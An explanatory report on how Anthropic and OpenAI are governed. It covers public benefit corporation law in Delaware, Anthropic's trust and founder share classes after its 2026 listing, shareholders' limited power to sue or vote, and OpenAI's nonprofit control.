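# Public-benefit and trust-based governance at AI developers, and whether public investors can see who decides

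## What are these governance structures, and why did AI developers adopt them?

Under public-benefit and trust-based governance, investors fund a company while other people choose most or all of its directors. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A trust elects most of its directors, and its seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also runs its business through a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation appoints that company's board. Both developers built these arrangements while they were private and could negotiate terms with each large investor. Since November 2026 anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic's stock, so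 who decides there now matters to public shareholders, the outside investors who hold ordinary listed shares.

### Shares, votes and the board

A corporation's charter is its public founding document, which sets the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Shareholders, also called stockholders, elect a board of directors. The board hires the officers, above all the chief executive, and the officers hire and direct everyone else. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, which applies both to Anthropic and to OpenAI's business, gives the board the power to manage the company or direct those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. This exception gives companies considerable freedom to design their own governance.

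Shareholders ordinarily vote on who sits on the board and on a few major matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, but not on products, prices or hiring. This gives them indirect but strong control over the company. In a 2023 explanation of its structure, Anthropic pointed out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when shareholders do.

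A share usually carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a company's charter can separate the two. In an invented company, Lantern Robotics, the founder owns 20 of the 100 shares and outside investors own the other 80. If every share carries one vote, the founder receives a fifth of any profit the company pays out, casts a fifth of the votes, and loses any election in which the investors agree. If the charter instead gives the founder's shares ten votes each, the founder has 200 votes to the investors' 80, or 71% of the total, and can elect the whole board while still receiving only a fifth of the profits paid out. The founder could then sell ten shares, which would typically convert to one vote each, and still outvote all the other shareholders by 100 to 90.

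A company can also give votes to someone with no claim on its profits. Lantern's charter might create one extra share that pays nothing but elects three of the company's five directors, and the company might issue that share to a trust. The other shareholders would still divide all the profits, but they would elect only two directors. Since the founder casts 71% of their votes, the founder would choose both, and the outside investors could not choose any directors despite owning 80% of Lantern.

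Anthropic's arrangement is close to this. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the directors through stock with no economic rights. A single founders' share, also without economic rights, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The charter sets that figure as a percentage, so issuing new shares cannot dilute it. By contrast, Lantern's founder, who holds 20 ten-vote shares, would lose the majority once the company issued 120 new ordinary shares.

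### The legal devices, and the limits of legal power

Both companies' governance structures are built on the public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a PBC differs from an ordinary corporation. He said Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, whatever they thought of Musk as the owner of a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have taken concerns about his ownership into account. A Delaware court has since held that PBC directors need not pursue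 the highest price at the expense of the public benefit, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, such as a donor's children. In a purpose trust, they manage it to achieve a stated purpose, and no beneficiary has a claim on the assets. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a purpose trust. Its chief asset is the special stock that elects directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside counsel, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this stock has almost no value as a financial claim.

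Nonprofit control has a similar effect. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to private owners, but it can own stock in a business and hold the right to appoint its board. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the equity in OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, but appoints and can remove all of its directors.

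Founder supervoting stock is the most familiar of these devices. Lantern's ten-vote shares are a hypothetical example, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap hold real ones. Founders use such stock to withstand pressure from shareholders after a listing, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted. It does not require a public mission, and it protects careful and reckless founders equally well.

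All of these devices allocate formal authority, which is the legal right to make a decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished this from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, and argued that real authority depends on who has the information. Suppose Lantern's directors know enough to judge 30 of the year's 100 largest decisions for themselves, and follow the chief executive's recommendation on the other 70. The board has formally made all 100 decisions, but the chief executive has settled 70 of them. This need not be a failure, because Aghion and Tirole argued that a subordinate with real authority shows more initiative, although the superior loses some control. The conditions they listed that shift real authority to subordinates include an overloaded superior and an urgent decision, and a part-time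 board overseeing a fast-moving AI developer is likely to meet both. A charter records only formal authority, so an investor who has read all of it may still not know who effectively controls the company's decisions.

### Why the developers wanted distance from their investors

Building the most capable AI systems takes more money than founders or donors can supply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total Anthropic had raised by its October filing at $141 billion. The company still had $131 billion of it, but also had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Investors who supply such sums ordinarily get votes, which let them replace a board that turns revenue away. The developers foresaw cases where turning revenue away would be right, such as when a company finds that its newest model is dangerous and that holding it back would cost investors billions. Under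 the usual rules, those investors could install directors who would release the model.

Anthropic's 2023 explanation gives the fullest argument for these structures. It rests on externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction for people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. So the larger a company's externalities, the less well a board that answers only to shareholders will serve everyone else. Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be the largest yet, ranging from threats to national security and humanity to great gains in health, and that law and social norms had not caught up.

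Anthropic did not think public benefit status was enough. That status permits directors to weigh the public's interests, but the public cannot hold them to it, and shareholders would still elect the directors. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial stake. It expected the Trust to deal with extreme cases rather than everyday business. The Trust could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against theft by a foreign state, before trying to be first to market.

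Anthropic says it took investors' money because useful safety research requires work on frontier models, which commercial success pays for, and because only a viable competitor can draw rivals into what it calls a "race to the top" on safety. Morley and colleagues, who designed the Trust, reported that the founders likewise believed safety and profit go hand in hand. They are not neutral, but they are good witnesses to what the company intended. If safety and profit nearly always coincide, the Trust will seldom have anything to do, and years without conflict will be little evidence of whether it works. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

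The 2023 argument also does not justify all of the present structure. It supports giving votes to people without a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's founders have such an interest, even though they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so the 50.1% vote they received just before the listing needs a separate defense. The usual defense is that founders who built a company around a mission are its best guardians. That may be true of these founders, but it is a claim about particular people rather than about incentives, which were the basis of the externalities argument.

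OpenAI's founders, by contrast, announced it in 2015 as a nonprofit research company, free of any need to earn a financial return. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, which took investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI explained that it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it wanted to raise the money without giving up its mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude that Anthropic deliberately chose to let outsiders override its investors, whereas OpenAI inherited the arrangement and cannot easily discard it, because Delaware and California regulate the nonprofit.

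### What insulation takes away

It is hard to protect a cautious board from investors without also protecting an incompetent or self-serving one, because investors can remove either with the same vote. If a board protected from that vote cancels a profitable product, it can say it did so for humanity's sake. An outside shareholder will have trouble telling whether that is true, because there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity to compare with profit.

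Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's trustees and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit "agents without principals" because they exercise power on behalf of a mission and answer to no one who could replace them. Because the mission is open-ended, no pay scheme can reward them for achieving it. Earlier critics concluded that such guardians would do too little and give in to founders, investors and employees who hold stock. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but add that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

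Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 it let the licensee keep selling in Israel permanently, which the directors had tried to prevent. The other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. Several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors.

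Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are not many. The second is also open to dispute, because it shows guardians defeating their own mission only if the board acted out of concern for safety. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. Even if the review is right, the episode supports the simpler half of the objection, that a board with no duty to please investors nearly wiped out their investments. Fried has also disclosed serving as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

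Anthropic anticipated the problem. Its 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter think this "kill switch" makes a disaster at Anthropic much less likely than at OpenAI, where investors have nothing like it. But trustees are less able to stand up to shareholders who can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter also published in May 2026, before the October filing showed who would hold the votes. Mowshowitz reads that filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the check on the Trust rests largely with the people who run the company rather than with outside investors, even though the main purpose of shareholders' votes is to restrain those people.

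Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that concerns the public more than investors. If one developer holds back a dangerous product, they argue, rivals without guardians will take the business and society will gain little. Anthropic hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and leads others to follow its example. Both sides agree that a careful company cannot protect the public if it falls far behind its rivals.

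### Who is listed, as of December 2026

Before the listing, there was some doubt about how much investors would pay for shares with so little power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that public benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock. The offering still raised a record $81.3 billion, and Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading on Nasdaq, 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first-day rise is weak evidence of how investors value their lack of votes, because they were also buying into one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world.

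The previous record belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so investors can buy a stake in xAI only by buying SpaceX stock. Google, which develops the Gemini models, has had public shareholders since 2004.

OpenAI remains private. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work still to do on safety, alignment, and cooperation between industry and governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By early December the company had not made the draft public,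 so outsiders who want to understand its governance must rely on its own announcements and its commitments to state attorneys general. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well such a company is run because the law requires it to publish so little.

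## What does public benefit status require, and who can enforce it?

The eight sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to consider people other than shareholders, but only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Otherwise, a PBC is an ordinary Delaware corporation, with the same kinds of shares, votes and meetings.

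### Three interests and no weights

To become a PBC, a company must state in the heading of its charter that it is one and name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such. Artistic, medical and religious effects are among the listed examples, and the benefit probably doesn't have to relate to the company's business. According to the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic's stated benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term.

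The directors must then balance this benefit with shareholders' returns and the interests of the people whom the company affects. At an AI developer, those people include its users, its staff and the neighbors of its data centers. Their interests can differ from the long-term interests of humanity. For example, a new data center might help the company do important safety research but raise electricity bills in the next town, and the directors would have to consider both effects.

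The subchapter doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion, but its developer's directors think there is a small chance that it would help someone make a biological weapon. One board might release the model with safeguards and another might withhold it, and each could defend its decision as a balance of the three.

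### What ordinary directors owe

The best-known illustration of the ordinary duty is *eBay v. Newmark*, decided in 2010 by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, charged for very few of its listings, and Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the company, preferred it that way. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several defensive measures, including a "poison pill", a plan to issue cheap new shares to everyone else if eBay bought more stock or sold its whole stake to a single buyer. They argued that they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler struck the plan down, reasoning that because the directors had chosen a for-profit company, they had to promote its value for the benefit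 of its stockholders and could not use a poison pill to defend a culture for its own sake.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more listings, and its directors had passed up that revenue for years without any court objecting. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts defer to directors who inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and act for some rational business purpose. If shareholders sued an ordinary corporation's directors for withholding a dangerous AI model, the directors could cite the lawsuits, regulation and loss of customers that a disaster would bring, and would very likely win. Chandler ruled against Newmark and Buckmaster partly because the reason they gave had so little to do with shareholders, whereas the directors of a PBC can give such a reason openly.

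The difference is greatest when a company is for sale. Since the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon* decision of 1986, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation have had to seek the best value reasonably available for its shareholders. This duty underlies the Twitter example that Stavros Gadinis gave in the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. In April 2022, Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, 38% above the price before his stake became public. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill the next day, but within two weeks it agreed to sell. According to Gadinis, distrust of Musk was not a valid reason to refuse such a high price.

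The ordinary rule is a little less strict than the example suggests. Delaware lets directors turn down an offer they honestly think is too low. In 2011 Chandler allowed the board of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, to keep its poison pill against a cash bid the board considered inadequate. Twitter's directors could therefore have refused Musk's offer as too low if their advisers' valuation had supported that, but they had no way to refuse a good price for the public's sake.

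Until July 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on what the directors of a PBC owe. The first case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a private PBC that finances international students and ran short of cash in early 2025 (Reed Smith, *Decision of first impression*). A committee of independent directors negotiated a loan from two existing investors that, if converted into shares, would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit in the ruling that freed PBC directors from the *Revlon* duty. He contrasted them with the directors of ordinary corporations, who act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*).

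The ruling can cost investors money. Suppose Lantern Robotics, the invented company with 100 shares, is a PBC whose purpose is safety in the home. One buyer offers $60 a share and plans to shut down Lantern's recall program, and another offers $55 and promises to keep it. Lantern's directors can take the lower bid, which leaves the shareholders $500 worse off. Likewise, if Anthropic's board and founders ever agreed to sell the company, public holders of its ordinary shares could not insist on the highest price.

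### Who can sue

The people whom the balancing duty is meant to help cannot enforce it. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue the company under ordinary law, for negligence or a defective product, but cannot sue its directors for breaching the balancing duty. The subchapter also does not assign any regulator to enforce the duty.

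OpenAI is a partial exception, because a nonprofit controls it and state attorneys general oversee nonprofits. Delaware's attorney general spoke of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable" in a statement published by Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* had warned that under an earlier restructuring plan, the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public's interest. Anthropic has never had a nonprofit above it, so it has no such oversight to replace.

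Only shareholders with enough stock can enforce these requirements. In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder with a single share can bring a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, against the people who run it. The open casebook H2O notes that the drafters of the PBC law added a minimum holding. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

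For Anthropic, the two tests require stakes of very different sizes. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering at $83 a share, so a $2 million stake is about 24,100 shares. A 2 percent stake would cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported by Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That is about 361 million shares, more than a third of the 980 million in the offering.

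The lower figure applies only because Anthropic is listed. Just before trading began, enforcing the balancing duty would have required holding roughly $30 billion of stock at the offer price. The listing cut that requirement by a factor of 15,000. OpenAI Group is still private, so its threshold remains 2%.

Plaintiffs don't have to spend $2 million to sue. They only need to own shares worth that much between them. A medium-sized pension fund may already hold enough. At the offer price, so would 241 people with 100 shares each, worth about $8,300 per person. The test uses the shares' value on the day the suit begins, so if Anthropic's stock fell to half the offer price, plaintiffs would need about 48,200 shares.

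The Trust does not seem to qualify. According to the Associated Press, its special stock is a single share that it cannot sell. That share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market value. The Trust can try to replace directors who neglect the mission, but as the subchapter is worded, it could sue them over the balance only by joining with shareholders who meet the threshold.

### Why a suit would be hard to win

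A pension fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock might believe that the board released a model too early. To bring a derivative suit, the fund must have owned shares when the board made that decision. It must also persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should bring the claim. Both requirements apply at any Delaware corporation.

The fund would then have to overcome a protection specific to PBCs. The Delaware Code treats directors as having met their duties in a balancing decision if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the MPower case, Cook took the last condition to mean that the decision must not amount to waste, which in law means giving away a company's assets for almost nothing. Hardly any real decision is that bad, so the fund would have to show a conflict of interest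 or a failure to gather information.

Owning stock in a PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. A conflict would therefore be difficult to establish from stock ownership alone, even though directors of a technology company often hold a great deal of its stock and could gain enormously from releasing a model early. A director who also owned part of a customer waiting for the model would be easier to challenge.

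The fund has a better chance if it can show that the board was uninformed. If directors approved the release without seeing test results that pointed to a serious hazard, they could lose their protection. Proving this takes internal documents. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect minutes and board papers, although its legislature narrowed that right in 2025. A board can also guard against this argument by reading the test results and recording that it did, whatever it then decides.

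Even a successful suit might produce little money. Delaware companies can use their charters to exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under the PBC subchapter, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict and the charter does not say otherwise, so the exemption can cover it. A court could still block a transaction or order the company to change course. But any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, and a lawyer working for a share of the recovery would have little reason to take the case.

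MPower's shareholders also lost because of what they chose to challenge. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the plaintiffs' main complaint was financial, that the committee had not properly checked the market for better terms. They did not challenge how it had balanced all three interests. Cook also raised a possible stricter test for sales of control, which Reed Smith calls "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but did not apply it and suggested that the committee would have passed. Simmerman's firm represents Anthropic, and law firms that write about such rulings generally advise boards, so they would probably welcome this one, but their accounts agree about what Cook decided.

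All of this concerns shareholders who wanted more money. As of that ruling, no Delaware court had decided a shareholder's complaint that a PBC's directors had done too little for the public. The $2 million threshold makes such a case possible at Anthropic, though nobody has brought one, and the statute's wording suggests it would usually fail.

### The report to shareholders

At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The Delaware Code requires the statement to cover the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

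The board chooses the objectives and the measures, and assesses the company against them. If Lantern's purpose is safety in the home, its board could count injuries per million hours of robot use. It could also count the hours of safety training its engineers receive, a number that rises with the training budget even if injuries rise too. Both are objective facts, so either would satisfy the rule. A charter or bylaws can add requirements, such as annual statements, publication or an outside standard, but the law does not require any of these, and it sets no penalty for a company that skips its statement.

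Evidence from other states suggests that many benefit corporations fail to report as required. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had complied in states that require public annual reports. That study is old, and a company with Anthropic's lawyers is much less likely to forget. Delaware's compliance rate is harder to establish because a private PBC need only send its statement to its shareholders.

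Once a company is listed, it cannot realistically keep secret a statement it sends to its many public shareholders. It must send at least one in any two-year period, so Anthropic's new investors should have theirs by November 2028 at the latest. How much they will learn from it is less certain. The experts the Associated Press consulted said Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps worried that people inside Silicon Valley, convinced that their work is good for humanity, might not even ask the right questions. Gadinis was more hopeful and expected a listed company to disclose more than the law requires, because investors would keep asking and the company would want their trust.

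### Giving the status up

Under Delaware's 2013 law, an existing company needed approval from the holders of 90% of its shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed approval from the holders of two-thirds to drop the status. The law also gave some dissenting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and require the company to pay them that amount. In 2015 the legislature lowered the threshold for becoming a PBC to two-thirds.

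Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), a copy of the code from that period, lists a section on the "votes required". The 2020 amendments removed those special votes, so a company now adopts or drops the status in the same way it makes most other charter amendments. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. This made the status more attractive to companies that already had public shareholders. Veeva Systems, a software developer listed since 2013, converted in 2021.

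It also made giving up PBC status easier. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of general votes would meet the statute's default threshold without any other shareholder's support. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would also have needed about a third of everyone else's votes. They still could not act alone, because the board has to propose the amendment and the Trust elects most of the board. An investor judging how secure Anthropic's status is would therefore need to look at the Trust, and at any special conditions in the charter, before relying on the PBC statute.

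xAI has already shown that a developer can drop the status without the public noticing. It incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation there in April, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". On paper Nevada asked more of it than Delaware would have. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that the company would need an outside assessment every year and would have to publish a report on its impact.

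In May 2024, xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit corporation status after about 13 months, according to *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's index comparing AI developers' safety practices. xAI still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025, and the change had not yet been reported in the news. xAI was private at the time. A listed company would find it far harder to make such a change quietly, because it would have to put the amendment to its public shareholders and disclose it under securities law, but it could still make the change if it had enough votes.

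### Does the status change what directors do?

In 2023, Anthropic described the status mainly as permission. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) went further after the MPower ruling, writing that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. Directors do have that duty, but courts will rarely second-guess how they perform it, so in practice it is close to permission for a board determined to do as it likes.

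The permission also protects directors whichever way they decide. Directors who hold back a lucrative model because they think it is dangerous have a good defense against shareholders who want the revenue, as the developers intended. If they read the same test results and release the model, they have an equally good defense against shareholders who think the release is reckless. The Associated Press noted that shareholders generally dislike the arrangement because it gives the board more power at their expense. The public gains from this shift only if directors use their added power on its behalf.

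Some evidence suggests that they do. Gadinis cites a letter in Anthropic's prospectus in which the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". He contrasts this with SpaceX's prospectus, which promoted a "Spicy" mode for Grok's image generator and an "Unhinged" voice mode. Anthropic is a PBC, while SpaceX owns a developer that gave up benefit status.

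It is hard to attribute the difference to the legal form, though, because people who care about safety are more likely to choose that form and might have behaved the same way without it. Google DeepMind, whose parent is an ordinary corporation, published a framework for managing severe risks from its models in May 2024, within a year of Anthropic's first such policy. xAI was still a benefit corporation when it launched Grok in November 2023 and advertised it as willing to answer questions that other systems refused. Its approach changed little after it dropped the status. These are only a few companies, and there are not many more to study. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be, and the Associated Press observed that the others are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

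Public benefit status probably affects procedure most reliably. Because the law protects only informed decisions, a PBC's lawyers have good reason to make sure that directors see evidence about the people a decision will affect, and that the minutes record it. An ordinary board might never ask for that evidence. At a PBC, a director who already had doubts about a release could cite both the evidence and a legal duty, which could matter in a close vote. This would do little against a majority that had made up its mind, and shareholders who disagreed with that majority would have to rely on the rules for electing directors.

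## How does Anthropic divide votes among its trust, founders, employees and investors?

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only the listed one, Class A, which carries both a claim on profits and a vote. Class N carries a claim on profits but almost no votes, and Classes E, F and T carry only votes. In a general vote, Classes A and F decide most shareholder matters, including mergers, most charter amendments, shareholders' own proposals, and the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The table draws on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and, for how the special rights end, on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

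| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes | What ends the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, the founders and other investors | Full | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Nothing; the class gains the whole general vote if Class F ends |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters | The filing's cover names no end |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote | Fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days |
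| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires | Usually converts to Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No expiry date |

Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, based on the offer price and the reported $1.5 trillion valuation. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, as do Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the suppliers that bought stock alongside the offering. These holdings make up about a third of the company. The remaining shares, roughly 12 billion, are Class A and together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the single Class F share carries about 12 billion votes.

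The shares sold in the offering are about 8% of Class A, so their buyers received about 4% of the general vote. Their share of the vote will shrink if the business partners sell their stock. If Amazon sold its whole stake to unaffiliated buyers, those shares would become Class A, and every existing Class A share would lose nearly a fifth of its voting weight, while Class F would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

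### When every public shareholder objects

Suppose the founders back a new stock plan for executives, and every public shareholder votes against it. The Founder LLC's 50.1% of the votes would be enough to pass the plan. The founders would presumably also vote their own Class A shares in favor, making the result roughly 57% to 43%. If some public shareholders didn't vote, the margin would be wider.

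Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning to investors that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". A proposal from public shareholders, such as one asking Anthropic to publish more about its safety testing, would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every public shareholder voted for it.

Delaware law makes one exception, giving a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change that class's special rights. Anthropic could not halve the voting power of Class A alone without Class A's approval. Class F shares would not count in that vote, but the founders' and employees' Class A shares would. Delaware's Supreme Court has also limited the protection to rights that the charter gives to the class itself, so an amendment that hurt public shareholders in another way, such as by making directors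 harder to sue, would go to the general vote.

### When the founders disagree

The Founder LLC starts with all seven co-founders as members: Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A vote unless a majority of the remaining founders agree on a position.

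If three founders support a merger, three oppose it and the seventh abstains, the Founder LLC's votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. When Class A holders vote 70% against the merger, the LLC's votes therefore contribute 35.1 percentage points against and 15 in favor. Adding the Class A votes brings the total to 70% against and 30% in favor, the same result as if Class F did not exist, and the merger fails.

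Deadlocks will be rare, because seven founders who all vote yes or no always produce a majority. A deadlock requires an abstention, an absence, an even number of continuing founders, or a choice among more than two options. But when six founders are evenly divided, the seventh can vote yes, vote no, or abstain and let Class A decide. The founders' own Class A shares, about 14% of the class, would still count in that decision.

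The rule also means that fewer people could control the company's general vote if founders leave the LLC. Control currently takes four of the seven founders. If four left, two of the remaining three could direct 50.1% of the votes. Those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, who are siblings.

### Seven seats on the board

The Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board with its Class T share, and no other shareholder takes part in that choice. The general vote fills the other three. If public shareholders united behind three rival candidates, the founders would defeat all three with the Founder LLC's 50.1%, so public shareholders would choose no directors.

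Before the listing, investors had their own board seat. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders, typically the venture investors who fund a private company, elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now covers all three seats, so the founders gained control over the one that had belonged to outside investors.

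The Trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three on anything the board decides, including whether to dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not then remove those four, because only the Trust can remove directors it elects. But the Trust cannot order its directors to do any of this. Popular AI notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The Trust's directors must use their own judgment, under the same balancing duty as the other three.

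The Trust can also lose its one-seat majority through a vacancy. One of the board seats the Trust fills had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so during those months the Trust could have lost a contested board vote only because it had not filled the seat.

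Zinner reports that, in the final prospectus, one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, which may be another weakness. If someone outside the Trust holds that approval, the Trust can be sure of only three seats by itself, the same number as the founders. To work out who controls the board, an investor would need to know who must approve that director and what happens if they refuse.

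Stokel-Walker asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. That depends on the decision. A merger generally needs approval from both the board and a shareholder majority, so either the Trust's directors or the founders can block one. Releasing a model does not need a shareholder vote. If the question reaches the board, the Trust's directors can refuse, and the founders then have only their three board seats and their influence as managers.

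### Control with a shrinking stake

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed in October. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so each founder owned about 1.4% and the seven together owned about 10%. They sold 23.65 million shares in the offering for nearly $2 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The company's new shares diluted their remaining stake, and they now own about 9%.

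If the founders give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they will together own just under 2%, but they will keep their 50.1% vote. With ordinary supervoting stock, their vote would shrink. The founder of Lantern Robotics has 20 ten-vote shares and casts 71% of the votes. If the founder gave away 16 of those shares and they converted to one vote each, the founder would have 40 votes out of 136, or 29%. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder can keep a say over the controlling vote after giving away 98% of their shares. If all seven did so, they would have a majority of the general vote while owning about 0.2% of the company.

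Shareholders can keep the votes on shares they give away. Exhibits to the filing show that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This matters little while Class F exists, but it would matter more after Class F ended, because Class A shares would then decide the general vote.

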